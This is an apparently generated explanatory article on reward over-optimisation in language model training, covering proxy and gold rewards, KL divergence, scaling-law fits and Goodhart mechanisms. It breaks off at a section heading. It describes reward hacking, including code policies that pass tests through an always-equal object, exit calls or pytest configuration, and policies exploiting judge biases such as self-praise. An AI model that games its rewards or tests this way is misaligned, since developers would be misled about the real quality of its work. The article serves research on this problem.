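# How proxy reward separates from gold reward during optimisation, and how the warning time is measured

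## Proxy reward, gold reward and the amount of optimisation

Reward over-optimisation happens when further training against an imperfect measure of quality makes a machine learning system worse by the standard its designers care about. Most current research on it concerns large language models. Developers first train such a model to imitate text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is the proxy reward. The standard it stands in for is called the gold reward when an experimenter can measure it. The model being trained is called the policy because it is mathematically a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

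Developers train on a proxy reward because scoring responses against the real objective is too slow and expensive. A reinforcement learning run can last for thousands or even millions of batches (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), and every response in every batch needs a score. Judging how helpful or factually accurate a response is requires careful checking by a person, as OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) points out. Some properties, such as truthfulness and safety, are also hard to define precisely enough for a program to check (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). Developers therefore use a model that predicts human preferences, a set of automatic tests, or another language model as a judge.

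### Three pairs of proxy and gold reward

Studying the gap between the two rewards requires a case where both are available. The best-known one comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Both of its rewards are reward models, neural networks that read a prompt and a response and return a single number. The gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, while the proxies have between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The proxies learned from 90% of those labels, and the rest were held back for validation. The labelling was designed to involve no humans so that gold scores would need only computing time.

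Raw reward-model scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to make the initial policy average zero. They also scaled the gold scores to unit variance and recalibrated the proxies against the gold model's preferences. Without a common scale, the proxy-gold gap (the difference between the two scores on the same outputs) would be arbitrary.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied policies that write programs for competition problems. The proxy reward is the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete set, run with the Python testing tool pytest, and the gold reward is the fraction passed in the complete set. The incomplete set can be exploited in three known ways, through Python's equality method, its exit command and a pytest configuration file. For example, if the task is to sort a list, a program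 can pass the proxy tests without sorting anything by returning an object whose equality method returns "true" for every comparison.

A third construction uses an AI judge, a language model that grades responses against a written rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the proxy is the judge's ordinary score plus a planted bonus:

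proxy = clean score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the response has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The clean score alone serves as gold. This makes the gap between proxy and gold unusually easy to interpret, since its average is α times the share of responses with the feature. If the feature is self-praise and 40% of responses contain it, the average gap is 0.2. The setup is somewhat artificial, because a real judge has many overlapping biases and nobody has a list of them.

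### How training raises the proxy reward

A reward model starts from comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to put a number on either. The standard method, which Lambert sets out in detail, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It goes as follows:

1. Collect a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label for the preferred one.
2. Give both responses to a language model whose output layer has been replaced or supplemented by one that returns a single score r.
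3. Convert the difference in scores into a predicted probability that the first response wins: P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
4. Adjust the network to reduce −log P for the response that actually won, and repeat over the whole dataset.

A response that scores 2 points higher than another has a predicted 88% chance of winning the comparison, while equal scores give each a 50% chance. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, so Gao and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves. In their experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size.

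The policy then learns from the scores by a policy gradient method. For each sampled response, the algorithm computes the direction in parameter space that would make the response more probable. It takes a step in that direction proportional to the response's advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. A negative advantage reverses the step. The main algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Gao and colleagues used, trains another network to predict the reward. PPO also clips each update, so that once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, that token stops contributing to the updates for that batch.

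Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used in both Beigi et al. and CHERRL, does not need a separate value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the policy writes eight programs, of which two pass every proxy test and score 1 while six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two passing programs get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If one of the two passed by the always-equal trick, both still get +1.73, because the advantage depends only on the scores and not on how the programs earned them.

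Best-of-n reaches high proxy scores without any training, by drawing n responses from the unchanged policy, scoring them with the proxy, and keeping the top one. It can compete with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, though perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites. Best-of-n is useful for studying over-optimisation because researchers can increase the optimisation by raising n and calculate analytically how far the result has moved from the original policy.

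### KL divergence as the amount of optimisation

"How far" needs a unit that does not depend on learning rates or batch sizes. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over responses y drawn from π of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often produces responses that π₀ would rarely have given. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. In a simple example from OpenAI, π samples from π₀ until a response falls in a chosen set, then uses that response. The divergence is then minus the log of the probability that a single sample from π₀ falls in the set. If that probability is 1%, the divergence is 4.6 nats.

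KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes in the policy, although it is not a true distance because swapping the two policies changes its value. Gao and colleagues therefore plot their results against d = √KL. The square root is also practical for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty (a term that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point). They found that KL then grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

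For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If all possible responses are ranked by proxy score, a response's rank can be written as a fraction u between 0 and 1, with the highest score at 1. The response scores higher than the other n − 1 samples with probability u^(n−1), so best-of-n selection multiplies its original probability by n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average log of that factor over the selected responses, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the highest of n random ranks, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 64 this gives 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, or d = 1.78. The divergence grows slowly after that, and reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000, so best-of-n suits only modest amounts of optimisation.

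Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. The derivation above assumes that ranks form a continuum, meaning that no single response carries much probability. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if the procedure always returns the better output, the KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.01 nats when n = 64 and δ is one in a million. The formula is therefore accurate for long free-form answers but much too high for yes-or-no questions.

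A second caution, from Gao and colleagues, is that KL is a good measure of optimisation within any one method but a poor one for comparing methods. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from where the last one ended. Some of the increase in KL may be unrelated to reward, because a policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL.

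### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

The general idea predates language models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Later writers on accountability wrote the broader adage known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The adage gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also suggests a more abrupt failure than the experiments show, since gold reward typically improves for a while before it declines.

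Over-optimisation and reward hacking are easy to confuse. Over-optimisation means that gold reward has stopped rising while optimisation of the proxy continues. Detecting it requires average scores at several amounts of optimisation. Reward hacking, as the term is used here, is a property of individual outputs. Beigi and colleagues call a solution a hack when its proxy score is high and its gold score is low. For their fixed set of test cases, this means at least 0.8 on the proxy and under 0.1 on gold. They put solutions that score at least 0.8 on the proxy and between 0.1 and 0.8 on gold in a separate category, "narrow-honest", because these solve part of the task.

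Hacks and a decline in average gold reward can each occur without the other. A policy may produce occasional hacks while its average gold reward is still rising, because legitimate solutions are improving faster than hacks are spreading. Gold reward may also decline without any answer that someone would call a cheat, because answers have become a little too long and too confident.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists over-optimisation as a near-synonym of reward hacking. The CHERRL paper defines hacking using averages over time, with the contribution from bias rising while true reward stays flat or falls, which is closer to describing a curve. Two papers that both report when "hacking" began may therefore have dated different events.

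Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task, measured in the same way. In over-optimisation, the improvement on the proxy is real and carries over to new prompts, as Lambert stresses, but the proxy measures something other than the intended goal.

### The limits of a gold reward

The gold reward is the standard the proxy is measured against in an experiment, but it can be wrong too. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, it is itself a learned model of human preferences. They say the main limitation of their experiment is that it cannot capture the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. This mismatch arises because labellers sometimes choose what merely looks right. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. Gao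 and colleagues also warn that reward models may make similar mistakes. If the proxy and gold rewards share a mistake, a response that exploits it scores well on both, so the measured gap between them is smaller than the gap between the proxy and what people want.

The other gold rewards also have limits. A complete test suite checks only the cases somebody thought to include. In CHERRL, "unbiased" means only that nobody has added the bonus, so Wang and colleagues describe the clean score as an operational reference for quality. The underlying judge still has its natural flaws, and a policy can exploit such flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which ones a policy will exploit first.

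CHERRL also shows that a second evaluator can miss the damage. After training on instruction-following data with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a policy trained without any bonus. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, by 10.5 to 8.5. Using Arena-Hard as the gold reward would therefore have shown no harm. CHERRL suggests that the Arena-Hard evaluator may favour what the policy had learned to do.

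Outside such experiments, a trustworthy gold score is seldom available at every training step. Human judgements are expensive, and detecting such small effects takes a great many of them. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used a cheaper check by splitting the preference data in half, training one reward model on each half, and optimising against only one of the models. But two models trained on the same labellers' choices will share many errors. According to Wang and colleagues, reward hacking under AI judges often becomes visible only after training has gone wrong. Researchers are therefore interested in signals that can be measured during training without a gold reward, and in their lead time, which is the number of steps by which they precede the visible failure.

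## The measured curve: gold reward rises, peaks and falls

Gao and colleagues measured both rewards at many amounts of optimisation. Average gold reward first rises along with the proxy, then levels off, and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Two short formulas describe the gold curve, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning. Both can be used to calculate where the peak lies and how much gains slow before it.

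### How Gao and colleagues traced the curve

Most of the experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 series, already trained on human-written demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimised it against proxies of different sizes, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

Running best-of-n afresh for every value of n would be wasteful. It is cheaper to draw one pool of N responses to a prompt and sort them from worst to best by proxy score. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the response at rank i wins in this fraction of all possible subsets of size n:

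weight of rank i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score of best-of-n. With a pool of four responses and n = 2, the weights from the lowest proxy score to the highest are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same pool can be used for every n up to its size, N.

The curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. On a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the results for a 12-million-parameter proxy varied erratically. With n = 10 the winning answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it was a muddled description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34). With n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, better than the sponge. A developer who watched only a few prompts could easily see a peak where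 there was none, or miss a real one.

### Two formulas for gold reward

If d = √KL is the amount of optimisation, the fits are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, with the initial policy set at zero. The constants α and β are fitted to measurements. Broadly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast that gain erodes. Values fitted for one formula can't be used in the other, because βd and β log d grow at very different rates.

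The best-of-n formula passed an unusually strict test. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had only seen data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the new gold scores well when they extended best-of-n to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They fitted it to the low-KL part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the complete runs when they chose the formula.

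The reinforcement learning formula also fails near the start of training. Its slope is α − β − β log d, which becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and no real policy improves infinitely fast. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but Gao and colleagues found that it extrapolated substantially worse. The proxy scores rise roughly in a straight line with d, but they bend enough that no simple formula fitted them well. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their GPT-3 models could not do.

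### Where the peak lies

At the peak, a small increase in d makes no difference to gold reward, so the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n:

α − 2βd = 0, so d* = α/(2β)

Putting d* back into the formula gives a height of α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper prints α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the location of the peak.) For reinforcement learning:

α − β − β log d = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

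At that point log d* equals α/β − 1, so the bracket in the formula reduces to β and the height is βd*.

In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or an n of about 147. The proxy score in this example always equals d, so it rises in a straight line. The table shows both rewards through the peak.

| n (approx.) | KL (nats) | Proxy reward (= d) | Gold reward | Proxy-gold gap | Slope of gold reward |
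|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.56 | −0.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | −0.50 |

Six samples are enough for three quarters of the largest possible gain in gold reward, and 25 samples for 94% of it. The slope falls at a constant rate from the start, and gold reward peaks where the slope reaches zero. The gap between proxy and gold reward also grows from the start, so the peak is a late sign of their separation. By the time gold reward stops rising, half of the apparent improvement on the proxy is false.

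The reinforcement learning peak is much more sensitive to the constants than the best-of-n peak, because the ratio α/β sits inside an exponential. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats. Lowering β by a tenth, to 0.45, moves it to 11.5 nats, whereas the same change would raise the best-of-n peak's KL by only about 23%. A small error in fitting β can therefore produce a large error in the predicted peak, which makes it risky to forecast the peak from the early part of a run. In practice, OpenAI reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

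### From KL divergence to training steps

Lead times are counted in training steps, so the curve has to be converted from d to steps. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as the previous section explained. If a run reaches 1 nat after 100 steps, it will reach 4 nats after about 200 and 9 nats after about 300. The reinforcement learning formula then takes a convenient form. Writing x for the current step divided by the step of the peak, gold reward as a fraction of its maximum is:

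R/R* = x(1 − log x)

Both constants have dropped out, so every run that follows the formula has the same shape relative to its peak. In a run that peaks at step 1,000, gold reward reaches 33% of its maximum by step 100, 60% by step 250 and 85% by step 500. After the peak, it falls to 89% by step 1,500 and 61% by step 2,000.

The curve is very flat near its peak. Gold reward stays within 1% of its maximum from about step 870 to step 1,140, so an evaluation with a 1% error cannot locate the peak much more precisely than this 270-step range. A rule that waits for gold reward to fall 5% below its maximum would detect the decline at about step 1,330, about a third later than the true peak. Much of the apparent early warning from another signal could therefore come from detecting the decline in gold reward late.

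The conversion is only approximate and applies to runs like those of Gao and colleagues. With a KL penalty, KL levels off and the policy may never reach the peak, much like stopping the run early. Best-of-n uses samples rather than training steps, and in the table above, reaching d = 3 takes about 150 times as many samples as reaching d = 2.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies postpone the decline. When Gao and colleagues held the policy and the training data fixed, β fell smoothly for both methods as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy size and vary only β. This regularity let them predict the highest gold reward that a proxy of a given size would allow.

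Training on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although α and β changed less neatly with data than with proxy size. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Averaged across proxy sizes, training on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 expected from chance. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

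Policy size made little difference, although one might expect a larger policy to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same proxy-gold gap. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. It also had a lower KL after the same number of steps, so it would reach the same peak KL later in training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

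They also worked out what their formula implies if developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the proxy during the run. Suppose they do this k times at equal distances, α and β stay the same, and the distances add up. Then gold reward becomes:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Setting the slope to zero as before shows that the peak moves out to k times its original d, so four rounds would allow four times the distance. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It must fail for large k because the formula is unreliable over very short distances.

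### The same shape without a reward model

By 2024 many developers had replaced the separate reward model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more probable relative to the other than it was under the starting model. A coefficient sets the KL budget, which limits how far the policy may move from the starting model. Since DPO does not search for responses that a reward model scores highly, it is not obvious that over-optimisation should occur.

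In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven KL budgets for each. Gold reward was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, it rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, whereas the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

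Many runs with loose budgets performed best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to how little the data constrain the policy. Memorising repeated examples cannot explain it, because the models had not yet seen any pair twice. In their simplest example there are three possible responses, and the dataset prefers the first to the second once and the second to the first once. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two has the same DPO loss as one that always gives the third response, which nobody has judged. A policy can therefore have a low training loss and still behave very poorly, and in the experiments the loss was not strongly related to the win rate.

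Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d = √KL, fitted about equally well. The results support a hump-shaped curve in √KL more than the logarithm in particular.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, added a proxy to this kind of training and measured both rewards every 10 steps. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a language model acting as judge picked the better one, and a DPO update followed. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. They expressed its preferences as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players from wins and losses.

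When a policy was trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, its gold Elo rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating by the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971. On the conventional Elo scale, a policy rated 300 points below another wins about 15% of comparisons with it. Elo ratings can't be compared directly with the formula above, which uses reward-model scores, but these results show that gold reward can fall quickly after its peak.

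This experiment also suggests that a more accurate proxy is not always safer. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. In Raychev and colleagues' tests, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that answered at once. Yet policies trained against the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The choice of gold evaluator may explain part of this result, since it also answered at once and had the same kind of training as those judges. A smaller follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

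### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues showed that more comparisons help but did not find a formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so increasing only the larger one adds little.

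They derive this from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Their upper bound has two parts:

1. **The KL budget.** A policy that knows nothing about the rewards gains nothing on average. If an informed policy stays within K nats of it, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).
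2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

The smaller of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of that limit, by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses.

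Their advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The logarithm is 6.9 when pM is 1,000 and 13.8 when pM is a million, so a thousand times more data justifies twice the KL budget and raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The advice gives only a growth rate, partly because p is a simplification that nobody can readily measure for a real dataset. The bound also does not by itself predict a decline. If a policy made ideal use of the comparisons, its gold reward would level off at the bound, so the falls that other researchers observed must come from proxies that give inaccurate scores to responses the data do not cover.

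To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. A curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When they added noise that changed about a third of the preference labels, the curve explained 95% to 96%.

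The fit is excellent, but it doesn't clearly favour this formula over similar ones. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log M did almost as well with clean labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy ones. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 over the tested range and is nearly linear in log M there. The data do rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, up to about 8 nats, and did not train a policy, so it is still unclear whether the advice on K carries over to reinforcement learning.

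### Runs without a marked fall

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make gold reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n never lowers gold reward on average. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among responses after training. They found that gold reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common.

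One long training run shows a nearly steady rise in gold reward. In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to look at a chart and write Python code that reproduces it. Their proxy matches the text and graphical elements of the original chart with those of the reproduction, then scores wording, layout, style and colour. To check for delayed reward hacking, they doubled the usual training length to 2,000 steps and had GPT-4o score the charts independently. The two scores rose together for most of the run. After step 1,500 the GPT-4o score slipped from 3.6 to 3.5, the smallest change visible at one decimal place.

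The choice of proxy seems to have made the difference. When Duan and colleagues replaced the matching score with a score from an 8-billion-parameter judge model, the reward rose quickly to nearly its maximum while the independent score stayed low and flat. The same task can therefore produce an early divergence or almost none during a run, depending on how easy the proxy is to exploit.

The run does not show that the matching score is safe to optimise indefinitely. Duan and colleagues report no KL divergence, so we can't tell how far the policy had moved or whether 2,000 steps brought it near a peak. Because the top of the curve is flat, the small drop at the end could be noise or the start of a decline. The independent score is also a weak gold reward. On complex charts with several panels, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human judgements, compared with 0.46 for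 the proxy they were supposed to check. The test benchmark contains many such charts, so GPT-4o could have missed a moderate loss of quality.

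## Why selecting on an imperfect score separates the two rewards

A response can earn a high proxy score because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Selecting on the score therefore selects for both quality and error. Gold reward may rise more slowly than proxy reward, level off, or fall, depending on the kind of error. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart, or selection on noise, occurs with every imperfect measure.

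### Noise alone widens the gap

Suppose the proxy score of each response is its gold reward X plus an independent error Z. Gao and colleagues derive the average gold reward of responses with a proxy score of s:

average gold = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

E means the average and Var means the variance. The formula is exact if X and Z are both normally distributed, and nearly exact if X is normal and Z always stays close to its average. The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in proxy scores that comes from real differences in quality. If Var(X) is 1 and Var(Z) is 1/3, the fraction is 0.75. If a response scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy, its quality is on average 1.5 points above the mean, and the other half point comes from Z.

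With these variances, best-of-100 reaches an average proxy score of 2.90 and an average gold reward of 2.17. Best-of-10,000 reaches 4.45 and 3.34. The gap grows from 0.72 to 1.11, but gold reward also rises, and it keeps rising as more responses are sampled because the fraction is positive however large the noise. If noise is the only problem, the response with the highest score is still the best choice, although its gold reward will on average be lower than its score.

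Noise can therefore explain why gold reward lags behind the proxy from the start, but not why it peaks. Gao and colleagues connect this noise to the α term in their fitted curves. Proxy reward rises roughly in a straight line with d, so the difference between its slope and α measures how much of the early proxy gain is noise. In their calculation, collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy delays the peak but doesn't recover the gain lost to noise.

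### Heavy-tailed errors can cancel the gain

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme proxy score most likely comes from a single enormous error, so it gives almost no information about quality.

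Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when only responses that score above a threshold are kept. They prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than gold reward, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. It can't go lower, because a better response always has a better chance of passing, so it rises at first and then falls back. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a stronger effect when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's. In that case, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

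Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy where the proxy is reliable, may not help if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so one response in a million has an error above 100. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 1.5 points of average proxy reward at a KL of 0.08 nats. A policy that gives responses with errors above 10,000 just 0.1% of the time gains more reward with less KL, about 15 points at 0.02 nats. With a light tail such as e^(−x), the same two changes would gain about 1 and 10 points at KLs of about 0.9 and 10 nats, so the larger gain would require more KL.

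If the proxy rewards of the initial policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policies can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL close to zero. If gold reward is light-tailed, these policies must have almost the same average gold reward as the initial policy. Beyond these tail conditions, the result assumes only that reward depends on the finished text, so errors don't have to be independent of quality. The result proves that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely produce a different policy. Bounding the reward rules out the problem but may distort tasks such as trading, where very large gains and losses matter.

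The reward models did not appear to meet the heavy-tail assumption. They tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model on 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. These tests covered two fairly old models and a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

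Kwa and colleagues' theorems imply that stronger optimisation should raise gold reward without limit if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' curves, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

In one of their examples, average gold reward falls as the proxy threshold rises, even though errors average zero at every level of quality. Gold reward has a standard normal distribution. Middling responses, with gold between −1 and 1, have errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all others have no error. Average gold reward is 0.74 among responses with a proxy score of at least 1, 0.57 for scores of at least 2, and 0.34 for at least 3. It falls because most of the highest scores belong to middling responses with large positive errors. At extreme thresholds the average slowly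 recovers towards 1, although a footnote in the paper gives the limit as 0. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises different strengths of Goodhart's law without assuming independent errors.

### Unfamiliar outputs, misleading features and exploitation

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that works only within the observed range. In a change in regime, the relationship between the proxy and what it measures is different beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately up to its design limit and too low above it.

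Answer length illustrates the first case. Suppose gold reward is L − L²/4, where L is the length in hundreds of words. If the training responses are all under 40 words, the L²/4 term never exceeds 0.04, and a reward model could easily miss it and learn that the score is L. Gold reward peaks at 200 words and falls to zero at 400, while the proxy doubles over the same range. The gold curve has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with L in place of d. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term, and therefore most of the fall, to extremal Goodhart. They had seen optimised policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. On this account, β falls as reward models grow because larger ones are more robust on unfamiliar outputs.

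*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. The average across prompts can still change smoothly if different prompts reach the sharp change at different points in training.

Causal Goodhart occurs when optimisation changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Picking the longest of several existing answers will still tend to pick an informative one. But training can also make the policy pad its answers, which adds length without adding information. Proxy reward then rises while gold reward stays flat, unless the padding annoys readers or displaces something useful, in which case gold reward falls. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct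 manipulation of the measure as causal Goodhart, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything more.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A policy trained on a proxy has a similar incentive to raise the score by any available means. The programs described earlier, which return an object that compares as equal to everything, are an example of the result, although a policy can find such a trick by trial and error. Deliberate exploitation requires a policy that can work out how its outputs are scored and plan accordingly. Gao and colleagues' smooth curves may not hold for such a policy, and the departure from them could be abrupt.

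An exploit of this kind can earn the full proxy reward and no gold reward. Its effect on average gold reward depends on what it replaces. Each 10-percentage-point rise in the hack rate lowers the average by 0.06 if exploits replace solutions with an average gold reward of 0.6, but doesn't lower it if they replace failed attempts.

### The geometry of a turning point

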